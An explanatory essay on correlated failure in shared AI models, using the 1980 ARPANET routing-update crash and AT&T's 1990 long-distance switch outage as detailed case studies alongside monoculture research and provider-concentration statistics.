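# What historical network-wide software crashes teach about correlated failure in shared AI models

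## What is a correlated failure, and where could shared AI models have one?

Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Engineers who build aircraft, power stations and computer networks worry about this because they usually protect against breakdowns with spares, and a spare is useful only if it still works when the main part has stopped. In two standard examples, the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, broke down as a whole in 1980, and AT&T's long-distance telephone network did much the same in 1990. The machines in each network ran the same software, so a fault that could stop one could stop any of them. A similar arrangement has developed in the 2020s, as a great many products now send their work to a small number of AI models.

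### Three ways of failing together

In a common-cause failure, one shared defect or dependency disables several systems directly. For example, when a shared cable fails, every house on a street loses power, though no house affects its neighbour. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, heat, dirt, miscalibration and poor maintenance as typical shared causes in machinery, and warns that common-cause failures can make a reliability calculation dangerously underestimate risk. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reviewed fifteen years of incident reports from power plants and counted the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island among the events that involved common-cause failures.

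A cascading failure spreads from one system to the next. Suppose four people are carrying a piano downstairs and one lets go. The other three now bear more weight, so the weakest of them lets go next, and so on until the piano falls. The last carrier fails only because of the load the others left him. A cascade takes time and follows a path, so somebody may be able to interrupt it.

A self-sustaining failure continues after its original trigger has gone because the system's own reactions keep it going. For example, tapping a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker may make the speaker howl. The microphone picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The howl continues after the tap has ended, until somebody turns the volume down.

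A latent defect is one that does no harm until something sets it off, and a trigger here is the message, input, file or load that sets it off. Real accidents often mix the three kinds of failure, as the crashes of 1980 and 1990 both did. The popular account, in which one malformed message brought down a network, therefore leaves out most of what happened.

### The arithmetic of ten services

If ten online services are each down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, if they had been running since the universe began, they would have all been down together for about four thousandths of a second.

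If all ten services instead depend on one AI model that is down 1% of the time, and nothing else fails, all ten are down together 1% of the time. A customer who uses only one of the services would notice no change, since that service is still up 99% of the time.

| How the ten services fail | All ten down at once | At least one down | Average number down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% | 0.1 |
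| A shared cause explains a tenth of each service's downtime | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.1 |
| All rest on one model | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Total downtime is the same in every row. Sharing even makes it less likely that any service is down on a given day, because outages happen on the same days. A company that runs a single service therefore has little reason of its own to avoid the shared model. Sharing harms people who need some services to keep working while others are down, such as a hospital with a main system and a backup, or a government responsible for all the banks.

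The middle row is probably closest to real life, where services share some things and not others. If a common cause accounts for only a tenth of the downtime, the chance of a total failure rises from 10⁻²⁰ to one in a thousand. Once an appreciable part of the downtime has a common cause, that cause accounts for nearly all of the risk of a joint failure.

### Monoculture

A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software or model and so share its defects. The word comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) attributes the danger to the weakness that all members share, however strong each may be otherwise.

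Research on "algorithmic monoculture" began with decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal treatment to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off when everyone adopts it. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systems built from shared components reject the same individuals.

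*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes that the farming comparison carries over, arguing that critics have overstated the harm of sharing algorithms. Its main example is hiring. If every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm may well come top at the second, because the winner has already taken a job. And if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too, however many algorithms the firms use.

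This is a good argument about hiring, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. It does not extend to the ten services above, because when one service goes down, nothing guarantees that another stays up. The paper also suggests that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many interacting ones. That point does apply to the services, since a defect in a shared model needs to be found and repaired only once.

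### What services share when they share a model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and many people use for different products and tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Few companies train their own. A bank's chat assistant, a doctor's note-taking program and a programmer's coding tool may all send text over the internet to the same model and display its response. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this sharing as a source of single points of failure, because a fault in one model can reach every application built on it, including those in healthcare, finance and education.

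"The same model" covers several layers, however, and they fail in different ways.

The weights are the deepest layer. Every copy of the model has identical weights, so an input that causes an error in one copy is likely to cause errors in the others, though their outputs may vary somewhat because models usually choose words partly at random. This common-cause failure usually takes the form of a wrong answer. It can become a cascade if one service passes its output to another that uses it without checking it. If the services also store their output and read it back later, an error could sustain itself.

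Models with separate weights are not always independent, because developers train on overlapping data and many use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that distillation can pass defects from the teacher model to the student. Bengio and colleagues write that models from different developers sometimes seem to process information in similar ways, even though they were developed separately.

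The layer above the weights is the serving software, meaning the programs and hardware that route requests to a model and compute its answers. This layer most closely resembles the old networks because its machines pass work to one another. A defect in a new version can stop every machine that runs it, which is a common-cause failure. If a request crashes one machine and the router sends the request to another, that machine may crash too, starting a cascade. Overload can sustain itself because users and programs resend requests that time out, and the repeats keep the machines too busy to recover. Serving software can also garble answers even when the weights are sound, for instance through an error in its arithmetic.

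The third layer is the provider and its data centres, including their electricity, cooling, network links and the system that checks customers' passwords. Losing any of these can cut off many services at once. Failover, which moves work from a failed system to a substitute, can then turn the common-cause failure into a cascade if thousands of customers move to the same rival provider within a few minutes. Even services that use models from different developers may depend on the same cloud company's data centre.

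Operators can change safety filters and standing instructions faster than any other layer. A filter is a program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Standing instructions are text that the operator places ahead of every user's message. A new filter that is too strict could make every service on the model refuse legitimate work at once, and one that is too lax could let the same harmful request through everywhere. Both would be common-cause failures that occurred without any change to the model's weights.

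### Outages and wrong answers

Failures in these layers reach the user as either outages or wrong answers. In an outage, the user sees an error message, and a monitoring program can detect the failure within seconds and try a substitute. A wrong answer arrives on time and in the usual form, so a monitor that only counts responses and measures delays will record it as a success. Ten lenders whose software relies on one model could misread the same sort of payslip for weeks before anyone compared results.

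The arithmetic for the ten services also works for wrong answers, if we count inputs instead of hours. But independence is harder to define for mistakes than for power cuts, because even ten students who have never met will tend to miss the hardest question in an exam. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about AI models, arguing that whether they agree "too much" depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. A raw count of shared mistakes is therefore weak evidence of correlated failure unless researchers adjust for how hard the questions are.

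### How many depend on how few

Payment records are one measure of this concentration. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed spending by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI; 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Four lines of leading models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of the spending. The sample includes more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), but Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of the economy. Spending is also a rough guide to dependence, because a few very heavy users account for most of it.

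The same records probably miss a good deal of dependence. They leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes. A firm whose accounting package calls a foundation model depends on that model without paying its developer, and may not know it.

However, many businesses use more than one AI supplier. The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to far more than 56.8%, so at least half of the Ramp businesses that pay for AI must be paying both. Okta, a company that sells login software, found in its usage data that most of its enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. This diversity may protect them less than it appears to. A firm that writes code with one model and answers customers with another has a backup only if each task can move to the other model when its own fails.

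Regulators have asked about shared suppliers most directly in finance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed had internal workflows built on outside foundation models, and that 76% used OpenAI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 100 firms in Britain. According to *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed the results from the *Financial Times*, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies held 79% of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the outside systems they used.

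An earlier round of the British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), suggests that firms share cloud providers more than model providers. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of those that firms named, compared with 44% for the top three model providers. A bank that chose an unusual model might still have relied on the same data centres as other firms. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank reached a related conclusion in November 2026, that common technology can expose institutions to common risks even when one uses it for credit scoring and another for detecting fraud.

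Dependence on a few suppliers is enough for a common-cause failure, but it does not by itself show that AI models can fail as the ARPANET and AT&T's network did. Those crashes spread because every machine ran the same logic, the trigger reached all of them, and their normal reactions spread the failure or prolonged it. Copies of a foundation model clearly meet the first condition. The other two are less certain, since a copy answering a bank's customer and one helping a programmer receive different inputs and do not ordinarily exchange messages. However, the machines that serve those copies do pass work among themselves, and some AI services now read each other's output. Whether all three conditions hold for AI models may therefore differ from one layer to the next.

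## How did one corrupted routing update stop the ARPANET in 1980?

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET became unusable for about four hours. The main account of the crash is *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981) by Eric Rosen, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), which ran the network's control centre. Rosen pieced the events together from copies of the memory of the network's switches.

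The ARPANET stopped because three copies of one routing update, identical except for their sequence numbers, were in the network at once. Any one of them would have been acceptable by itself. The technology site Motherboard gives the popular but inaccurate version, in which every machine repeated a status message with a faulty timestamp.

### How the switches kept their maps current

The ARPANET's switches were small computers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs). An IMP took in packets, which are small blocks of data, and passed each one along a line towards its destination. It needed a current map of the network to choose the right line, so every IMP regularly sent out routing updates that listed the neighbours it could reach and the average delay on each line. The program required each IMP to send between one and twelve updates a minute.

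Updates travelled by flooding. An IMP that received a new update sent it to all its neighbours, they sent it to all of theirs, and the update almost always reached the whole network within about a tenth of a second. Each IMP also sent a copy back to the neighbour that had supplied the update, as a receipt. If the neighbour got no receipt within about 100 milliseconds, it sent the update again.

Flooding would never end if IMPs passed on everything they received, so each update carried a sequence number, which its source raised by one for each new update. A receiving IMP compared this number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same source. It recorded the new update and passed it on if the number was later, and otherwise discarded it.

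The sequence number had only six bits, so it ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. This meant that an IMP could not simply prefer the larger number, because update 2 might well be newer than update 61. BBN's rule treated the numbers as a circle. If a clock's hour hand pointed to 11 when you last looked and now points to 2, you assume that it has moved forward three hours, though it could in principle have gone back nine. The rule applied the same reasoning to a clock with 64 positions. Update n counted as later than update m in either of two cases:

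- n is greater than m, and n − m is at most 32; or
- n is less than m, and m − n is more than 32.

This is safe as long as numbers from opposite sides of the circle never coexist. At a dozen updates a minute, an IMP's numbers took at least two minutes and forty seconds to get halfway round, and by then its earlier updates should have been gone for minutes. To handle IMPs that lost contact with each other for a long time, BBN had each IMP accept any number from a source if it had received no later update from that source for a minute.

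### Three updates that outranked one another

When BBN's engineers examined the memory of several IMPs, they found that unprocessed routing updates filled almost all the buffers, the slots in which an IMP holds packets. All of these updates came from IMP 50, which had been malfunctioning just before the crash and was now off the network. Their sequence numbers in the queue repeated in the order 8, 40, 44.

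| Update | In binary | Later than | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | 40 | 44 is greater, and the difference is 4 |
| 40 | 101000 | 8 | 40 is greater, and the difference is exactly 32 |
| 8 | 001000 | 44 | 8 is smaller, and the difference is 36 |

The three numbers form a cycle in which each is later than the one before it. An IMP that had last accepted 8 would accept 40 and send copies to all its neighbours, then do the same with 44, and then with 8 again, because 8 is later than 44. The network designer Radia Perlman, in *Myths, Missteps, and Folklore in Protocol Design*, writes the pattern as x < y < z < x and notes that the more work the routers did, the more updates there were in the system. Even a healthy IMP 50 could not have ended the loop with a fresh update, because no number from 0 to 63 is later than both 8 and 40.

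The engineers still had to explain how the three updates could exist at the same time. Going from 8 to 40 should normally have taken two or three minutes and produced 31 updates in between, but there was no sign of those. They first wondered whether IMP 50's clock had been running ten or a hundred times too fast. Then they wrote the numbers in binary. Dropping the 1 that is third from the right turns 101100 (44) into 101000 (40), and then dropping the leftmost 1 gives 001000 (8).

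Dropped bits were a familiar hardware fault, and IMP 29, a direct neighbour of IMP 50, was dropping bits that day. Rosen concluded that only update 44 was probably real, and that one of the two faulty machines had sent it out again at least twice with a damaged number. Update 8 could instead have been the real one, with bits added to its number, but IMPs gained bits much less often than they lost them. Two lost bits are enough to explain all three sequence numbers, although Perlman's slides describe them as random.

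### The checks that missed the damage

Every update packet carried a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the packet's contents and the receiver calculates again. If a bit changes on the way, the two results differ and the receiver can detect the damage. But an IMP stored only the packet's contents, in tables, and built a new packet from them if it had to send the update again. If the stored sequence number had lost a bit in the meantime, the new packet contained the wrong number and a checksum that matched it.

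The fault in IMP 50 affected its communication with IMP 29, which may be why one of them had to retransmit the update.

BBN could have protected the tables by checking them at every use. Rosen writes that this would have used too much processor time or memory for a problem that might arise once a year, and the crash was the first of its kind in the year and a half that the routing method had been running. Perlman writes in her doctoral thesis, *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness* (1988), that the ARPANET required its switches to run a regular checksum over their program code. That check left out the tables, whose contents were always changing.

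The IMPs had another protection, parity checking, which detects a single dropped bit by recording whether each piece of memory holds an odd or even number of 1s. BBN had turned it off because most of the errors it reported were false, and because each report halted the IMP until somebody went to the site and restarted it. The decision was sensible for any one machine and spared the network many small interruptions, but it left all the IMPs vulnerable to a fault in one of them.

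The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* comes closer than most short accounts to explaining the crash. It attributes the crash to error checking that covered transmission but not storage, and to a method of clearing out old messages that could not handle several versions of one message at once.

### From full buffers to dead lines

Users' connections broke, and new attempts to connect produced the error message "net trouble", which meant that no physical path existed to the other machine. People from all over the country called the control centre. When the staff there dialled some of the IMPs that accepted dial-up users, the machines answered normally, but their lines to other IMPs were down.

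Neighbouring IMPs routinely tested the line between them by exchanging short messages called HELLO and I-HEARD-YOU. Routing had high priority, so the circulating updates took up most of the processor's time and buffer space, and an IMP often had no free buffer to receive a HELLO. After enough missed HELLOs, its software marked the line as down, even if nothing was wrong with the line.

After a line went down, it had to perform well for 60 seconds before it could carry users' data again, but it could carry routing updates during that minute. Normally, this was useful because it gave the IMPs at both ends a current map of the network by the time the line reopened. During the crash, it let lines that were still closed to users' data keep spreading the three updates.

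The routing code worked as BBN had designed it to throughout. Rosen found that the routes it produced were correct and consistent. The network failed because keeping the routes current left too little capacity for anything else.

All three kinds of failure contributed to the crash. Every IMP had the same defective comparison rule, and flooding carried the trigger from each machine to the next. The self-sustaining loop turned a brief fault into an outage of several hours, because it continued after IMP 50 had left the network. Without the loop, the damaged copies would have crossed the network once and disappeared.

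### An hour to diagnose, several more to repair

BBN's staff first tried the usual remedy, restarting some IMPs in their own building. These worked well until the staff connected them to the rest of the network, when the same symptoms returned. A restarted IMP has empty tables, so it accepts the first update it receives from any source. Each one therefore accepted whichever of the three updates arrived first, and then the other two.

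Restarting all the IMPs simultaneously would have ended the crash immediately, because no machine would have had a copy of the corrupted update left to pass on. The operators could not do this because, as Perlman points out, networks have no single control that resets every machine.

The failed restarts suggested that bad updates were circulating. The engineers first theorized that a malformed update had sent the routing program into an endless loop. This surprised them because they had worked hard to guard against malformed updates. The memory dumps showed that the theory was close but wrong. All three updates were well formed and had legal numbers, so a check that looked at one update at a time would have passed them.

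The engineers did not need a full explanation to restore the network. IMP 50 was down anyway, so they wrote a patch that made the other IMPs ignore every update from it. A restarted IMP could receive the bad updates again from its neighbours, but the patch made it ignore them, so the engineers could patch the machines one at a time.

Finding this remedy took no more than an hour, but applying it took several more. Most IMPs had no operator on site, and the control centre could command them only through the ARPANET itself. Sending a patch to every IMP normally took a few minutes, but with the network in this condition it could take three or four hours. Rosen considered controlling IMPs through the network perfectly satisfactory when a fault affected a few machines. The weakness appeared only when a fault affected all of them, because the network carrying the commands was then faulty too.

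The staff sent the repair out over the crippled network. According to Perlman's thesis, they loaded the patched program into the IMPs one at a time and, once the loop had stopped, reloaded the original the same way. Motherboard's statement that somebody had to shut down and restart every node by hand is therefore wrong.

Perlman thought the network's operators had been very lucky, because the IMPs were all identical, so one patch was enough, and because the operators had designed the routing method and written the code themselves. The uniformity that had exposed every IMP to the fault also made the repair much easier. A second version of the software might or might not have prevented the crash, but it would have needed a second patch.

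### A one-character fix

Rosen proposed a very small change to the comparison rule, replacing "at most 32" with "less than 32" in its first clause. Because 40 and 8 differ by exactly 32, 40 would no longer count as later than 8. 8 would still not count as later than 40, since the second clause requires a difference of more than 32. An IMP could still go from 40 to 44 and from 44 to 8, but it would stop there, because neither 40 nor 44 would count as later than 8.

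BBN planned to adopt the change, though Rosen warned that it could not rule out related problems. Arithmetic shows that he was right. Suppose one damaged copy of 44 had become 36 (100100) and another had become 8. Under the new rule, 44 is later than 36 (a difference of 8), 36 is later than 8 (a difference of 28), and 8 is still later than 44. The same update would therefore create a loop again, with only one more dropped bit. Any three numbers form such a loop if all three gaps between them around the circle are less than half its length.

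Rosen's larger objection was that the fix dealt only with routing. He thought the problem was that a high-priority process had run out of control and used up resources the other processes needed, and that it hardly mattered which process it was. BBN had tried to prevent this by limiting how many updates an IMP could generate. But the IMPs were passing on old updates, not generating new ones, so the limit did not slow the loop.

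He wanted each IMP to have an alarm that would detect when a high-priority process was using too much of the machine. The IMP would then switch to its "loader/dumper", a basic mode in which it carries no traffic but operators can restart or reload it remotely. With this alarm, every IMP would have switched to that mode in October 1980, and the control centre could have restarted them all much sooner. BBN's next model, the C30, was to use the same mode for memory errors that it could detect but not correct.

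The proposal assumed that the alarm would not go off by mistake. That was a big assumption, since BBN had already switched off another alarm, the parity check, partly because it was usually wrong. A false alarm from the new one could have been worse, because if ordinary heavy traffic had set it off, identical IMPs across the network might have stopped at about the same time.

### What later routing protocols changed

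Perlman went beyond repairing one rule and sought to make routing self-stabilising, meaning that the network returns to correct operation once somebody disconnects the faulty machine, whatever messages that machine has left behind. The routing method that failed in 1980 did not have this property, although according to her thesis the older ARPANET method it replaced did. She also points out that in a network that is not self-stabilising, an intruder can commit sabotage by sending a few bad packets and be gone before anybody has diagnosed the problem.

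She mentions in her slides that somebody had proved the failed algorithm correct. Such a proof covers only the conditions it assumes, and those presumably did not include a stored number changing by itself.

Perlman published her remedies in 1983, in a paper on fault-tolerant broadcasting of routing information. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Radia Perlman* (2017), she later designed a routing protocol for the computer maker Digital that became the IS-IS standard, and its concepts influenced another protocol, OSPF. The OSPF specification, Moy's *OSPF Version 2* (1998), addresses nearly every step of the 1980 crash.

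OSPF orders its 32-bit sequence numbers in a straight line rather than a circle, so the larger number is always the newer. If updates 8, 40 and 44 were circulating in such a network, routers would keep 44 and discard the other two. At the ARPANET's top rate of a dozen updates a minute, a router would take about 680 years to use all the numbers.

Numbering updates in a straight line also has a weakness. Perlman, Varghese and Lauck, in *Reliable broadcast of information in a wide area network*, a patent filed in 1989, point out that an error can turn a sequence number into a higher one, so a larger range does not by itself prevent the numbers from running out. A false high number would also outrank the genuine updates that came after it. In OSPF, a router that receives an update in its own name with a higher number than any it has used normally issues a new update numbered one higher. If the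 router is dead, as IMP 50 was, the false update eventually expires. Every update has an age, which rises while a router stores it and each time a router passes it on. When the age reaches a fixed maximum, the routers stop using the update for their maps and remove it.

OSPF also checks updates for corruption both in transmission and in storage. The router that creates an update calculates a checksum, which every other router stores with the update. Routers verify the checksum when the update arrives and periodically while they store it. If a stored update fails the check, the specification treats this as a program or memory error and calls for at least restarting the router.

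Finally, routers limit how often they accept updates as well as how often they create them. After a router accepts a new version of an update through flooding, it discards any further version that arrives within a minimum interval. Even if three updates somehow outranked one another, this limit would keep them from circulating as fast as the processors could handle them.

None of this guarantees good service while a faulty router is still connected and sending bad updates. Perlman's thesis addressed this harder problem with a design in which routers sign their messages cryptographically and working routers can keep communicating while others misbehave. She thought the need was growing because networks were beginning to combine equipment from many manufacturers. In an emergency like the one in 1980, their operators would have to get the source code for every version and find people who knew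 each one well enough to patch it, while the network stayed down.

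## How did AT&T's switches keep shutting each other down in 1990?

On the afternoon of Monday 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network began rejecting about half of all calls, and it took nine hours to recover. In mid-December the company had loaded new software into all 114 of its long-distance switches. A defect in that software could make a switch cut itself off if two ordinary calls reached it almost simultaneously just after a neighbouring switch had restarted. The switch then restarted, which put its neighbours at the same risk.

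Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave the trade magazine *Telephony* the most useful account of the failure. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduced it within days. AT&T also issued a technical statement, which the news site BTW Media summarises. Many retellings instead copy *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student's paper for a university course. The paper mostly agrees with AT&T, and where they differ, AT&T's own statements are better evidence.

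### How the switches arranged a call

The switches, called 4ESS, could each handle 616,000 call attempts an hour, according to the Bell Labs paper *Design of Recovery Strategies for a Fault-Tolerant No. 4 Electronic Switching System* (1982). They carried voices on one set of circuits and set up the calls over a separate signalling network called CCS7. When somebody in Boston dialled a number in Los Angeles, a switch near Boston first sent a short message to check whether the switch at the other end could deliver the call. The switches reserved a circuit only if it could. Otherwise, the caller heard a busy signal and the circuit stayed free for another call.

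A switch that lost its signalling could not set up calls, even if all its voice circuits were working. AT&T gave each switch two signalling processors so that one could take over from the other. The processors also kept a status map, a record of which other switches were in service.

The December software changed how a switch detected that another had recovered. Previously, a recovering switch A sent a message that it was working again, and switch B double-checked this. With the new software, A started sending calls without first sending that message. B treated the first call as the sign that A was back and updated its map.

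This was quicker, and it seems reasonable, since a switch that is sending calls is evidently working. But B now had to update its map while more calls from A might be arriving. BTW Media reports that AT&T wanted the software update to give switches faster access to a backup signalling network. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) reports that the company's chairman, Robert Allen, acknowledged the irony that the bug appeared to be in a feature added to make the network more reliable.

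### Six seconds in New York

At about 2:25 p.m., some of the equipment that connected a New York switch to its long-distance lines developed a fault that it could not correct. The switch reset the equipment, which took four to six seconds. During the reset, it accepted no new calls and sent the switches linked to it what Seese called a "congestion signal", so that they would stop sending it traffic. It then began accepting calls again. Up to this point, the recovery had gone as AT&T's engineers intended.

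Other accounts describe a different initial fault. Burke writes that a routine self-test showed the New York switch was near its load limits, and *Time* magazine's *Ghost in The Machine* (1990) describes a computer that wrongly registered an overload. The term "congestion signal" may have caused the confusion. A real overload is unlikely because the day was a public holiday, and Sims (1990) reported in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* that banks, government offices and many businesses were closed.

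Seese said that AT&T did not yet know why the equipment had failed. The reason would explain little about the outage, though, because company officials told Sims (1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*) that the trouble could have begun at any of the switches. A hacker told reporters that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch at the time, but Neumann notes that AT&T was certain that a hardware fault had triggered a software flaw, and could reproduce the flaw in its test laboratory.

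### The misplaced "break"

Burke's paper contains an outline of the faulty program, which was written in the language C. This is a simplified version:

```
1   while messages are waiting:
2       take the next message
3       switch (type of message):
4           case "incoming call":
5               if the sender is marked out of service:
6                   if the write buffer is empty:
7                       mark the sender as in service
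8                   else:
9                       break
10              process the call; set pointers to its optional data
11              break
12      work on the optional data
```

A pointer is a number that shows where something is in the computer's memory. The "switch" on line 3 is C's instruction for choosing between several cases, not a telephone switch. "Break" makes the program leave the nearest surrounding loop or "switch" instruction, not the nearest "if". The programmer apparently expected the "break" on line 9 to end only the "if", so that the program would continue at line 10, but it jumps to line 12 instead.

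Suppose that switch A has just recovered and sends switch B two calls:

1. The first call arrives. B's map shows A as out of service, and the write buffer is empty, so the program sends the map a note that A is in service (line 7). It then processes the call normally.
2. The second call arrives less than ten milliseconds later. The note is still in the buffer, and the map still shows A as out of service.
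3. Because the buffer is not empty, the program reaches line 9 and jumps to line 12. It has skipped line 10, so it has not set the pointers for this call.
4. Line 12 works on the optional data anyway. With the wrong pointers, it writes over other information that the processor needs.

If the second call had come a little later, the map would have been up to date and the program would not have reached line 9. Seese told *Telephony* that messages that arrived further apart did no harm.

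AT&T's source code is not public, so this outline is only a reconstruction. The story of the "break" was circulating by 19 January in an unsigned message, which Leonard (1990) quotes in an online discussion of programming languages. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash* puts the "break" in the other branch of the "if". Seese said only that the second message confused the software, which then tried to execute an instruction that made no sense. AT&T's technical statement mentioned damaged data and a gap of a hundredth of a second. A misplaced "break" would explain all this, but another mistake in handling the second call might too.

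Whatever the exact mistake was, other engineers wondered how it got past AT&T's tests. Stanley Chow, who worked on a competing switch at Bell-Northern Research, wrote in the RISKS Digest (1990), an online forum about computer failures, that simulating error recovery should have caught such a simple, reproducible bug. The TCAT note, which promotes a testing tool, argues that testers would very probably have found the error if they had run every branch of the program. Some programmers blamed C for making such mistakes easy. Clifford Johnson replied in the RISKS Digest of 26 February 1990 that people make errors in every language, and that the real failure was that AT&T's reviewers had missed this one.

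AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously but had not predicted this combination of events. This is plausible, because a test that checked a switch only before and after a restart would have missed the defect, which acted only while a neighbour was updating its map and only if two calls arrived close together. Chow thought that most engineers gave error recovery little attention because systems rarely need it, and that it is very hard to test.

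### How each recovery set off the next

Software in switch B detected the damaged data, marked the signalling processor "insane" and shut it down. The backup processor took over, but it ran the same program and received calls from the same neighbour. If another pair of calls arrived close together, it failed in the same way. Having two processors protected the switch against a broken part but gave little protection against a defect they shared.

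With both processors down, B was cut off from the signalling network. It sent messages that it was not accepting traffic, reset itself and began sending calls again. Its neighbours had marked it as out of service, so they had to update their maps when its first call arrived, which exposed them to the same failure that New York had triggered in B. The failures spread from switch to switch, and a switch that had recovered could fail again when a neighbour came back.

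The equipment in New York had needed at most six seconds to recover. Restarting a computer usually clears a fault of this kind, but in this network each restart could cause another failure, and these repeated failures kept the outage going for nine hours.

Every message was valid, like the three updates on the ARPANET. The congestion signals were accurate, and customers had really dialled the calls. Whether a switch failed depended on the time between two calls and what the switch was doing when they arrived. bad.technology's *AT&T Long-Distance Collapse* says that a recovering switch sent a status message that made its neighbours reset. But in Seese's account, the new software no longer waited for such a message, and an ordinary second call caused the failure.

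Seese explained that B shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. AT&T had built the network around this idea. Burke describes switches that constantly checked whether the others were "sane" or "crazy", and software that isolated any switch that was not working properly. This is a sensible way to deal with a fault in one machine, because the spare takes over, the other switches reroute their calls, and the bad data goes no further.

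AT&T had designed its switches to contain a failure by isolating themselves, but this did not work in 1990 for two reasons. The spare and the neighbouring switches all had the same defect, so there was no healthy machine to take over the work. An isolated switch also had to rejoin the network afterwards, and this put its neighbours in danger and spread the failure.

Chow added that recovery had made the problem larger even before it began to spread. One piece of equipment had failed in New York, but the switch stopped accepting calls on all its lines and signaled this across the network. He thought recovering one line should never be able to bring down a whole site.

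Carrying on with damaged data would also have been risky, since B might have sent calls to the wrong places or passed bad information to other switches. Burke suggests a middle course, in which a system deals with minor problems without shutting down. For example, B might have dropped the second call, forcing one caller to dial again, and rebuilt the damaged records while it kept working.

### Why sending fewer messages ended the outage

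AT&T stopped the failures by reducing the number of messages on the signalling network. A simple model shows why this could work before anyone had fixed the program. The model's numbers are illustrative, because AT&T's statements do not give the real message rates.

Suppose that a switch has just recovered and sends calls at random to each of the other 113 switches, at an average rate of *r* messages a second to each. The first message makes the receiving switch update its map. If a second follows within ten milliseconds, the receiving switch resets. When messages arrive at random, the chance of this is

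1 − e^(−0.01*r*)

where 0.01 is the ten milliseconds expressed in seconds. Multiplying the result by 113 gives the average number of new resets that one recovery causes.

| Messages a second to each switch | Chance that a second message follows within 10 ms | Average number of new resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.89 | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.2 |

The resets spread like an epidemic, which grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and dies out if each infects fewer than one. At one message a second, each reset leads to about 1.1 more, so the number of failing switches doubles roughly every six rounds. At half that rate, each reset leads to only about 0.6 more, so a chain that starts with one switch produces one or two further resets on average and then stops. Operators can therefore end the cascade by getting the average below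 one, without repairing the defect or blocking every dangerous pair of calls.

The threshold is not far from the traffic these switches could carry. At 0.89 messages a second to each of 113 others, a switch sends about 360,000 messages an hour, and it could handle 616,000 call attempts in that time.

The model may also explain why the software could run for a month without serious trouble. With an average of 1.1, about four out of five chains that begin with a single switch would die out by chance before they grew large. AT&T may have had several small failures of this kind that attracted no attention.

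The model ignores the backup processor, which made it harder to knock out a switch completely. It also ignores the calls that piled up while a switch was resetting. Burke writes that New York sent these out when it came back, and such a burst would have made close pairs more likely. BTW Media's summary suggests that a switch remained vulnerable for several seconds after the first call, not just for ten milliseconds. If any pair within four seconds could cause a reset, one message a second would lead to more than five new resets instead of 1.1. There would still be a threshold, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.36 messages a second to end the outage.

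AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. By late afternoon they had traced the trouble to the new software. At about 10 p.m. they applied what the company called software overrides, which suspended traffic on the backup signalling links and so reduced the load on the processors. The network was working normally by 11:30 p.m. Burke instead attributes the recovery to lower traffic late in the evening, which may have helped and would also have worked by reducing the load.

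The next day AT&T rolled its switches back to the previous program. Its engineers then reproduced the fault in a laboratory, corrected the software and tested it before they restored the backup links. As on the ARPANET, they had got the network running before they fully understood the fault. On the Tuesday, AT&T told its employees in a bulletin that the engineers were still looking for the root cause. The bulletin appears in the same online digest as Tamkin (1990).

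### What the outage cost

AT&T gave the best figures in its answers to questions about the outage, which appear in the same digest as Tamkin's letter. On a typical business day the network handled 110 million calls and completed between 80 and 85 million. On the rest, callers got a busy signal or hung up. On 15 January it handled 148 million calls and completed 83 million, or 56%. The number of completed calls was normal for a business day, but people had to dial far more often to get through. A Hilton spokeswoman told Sims it might take ten attempts.

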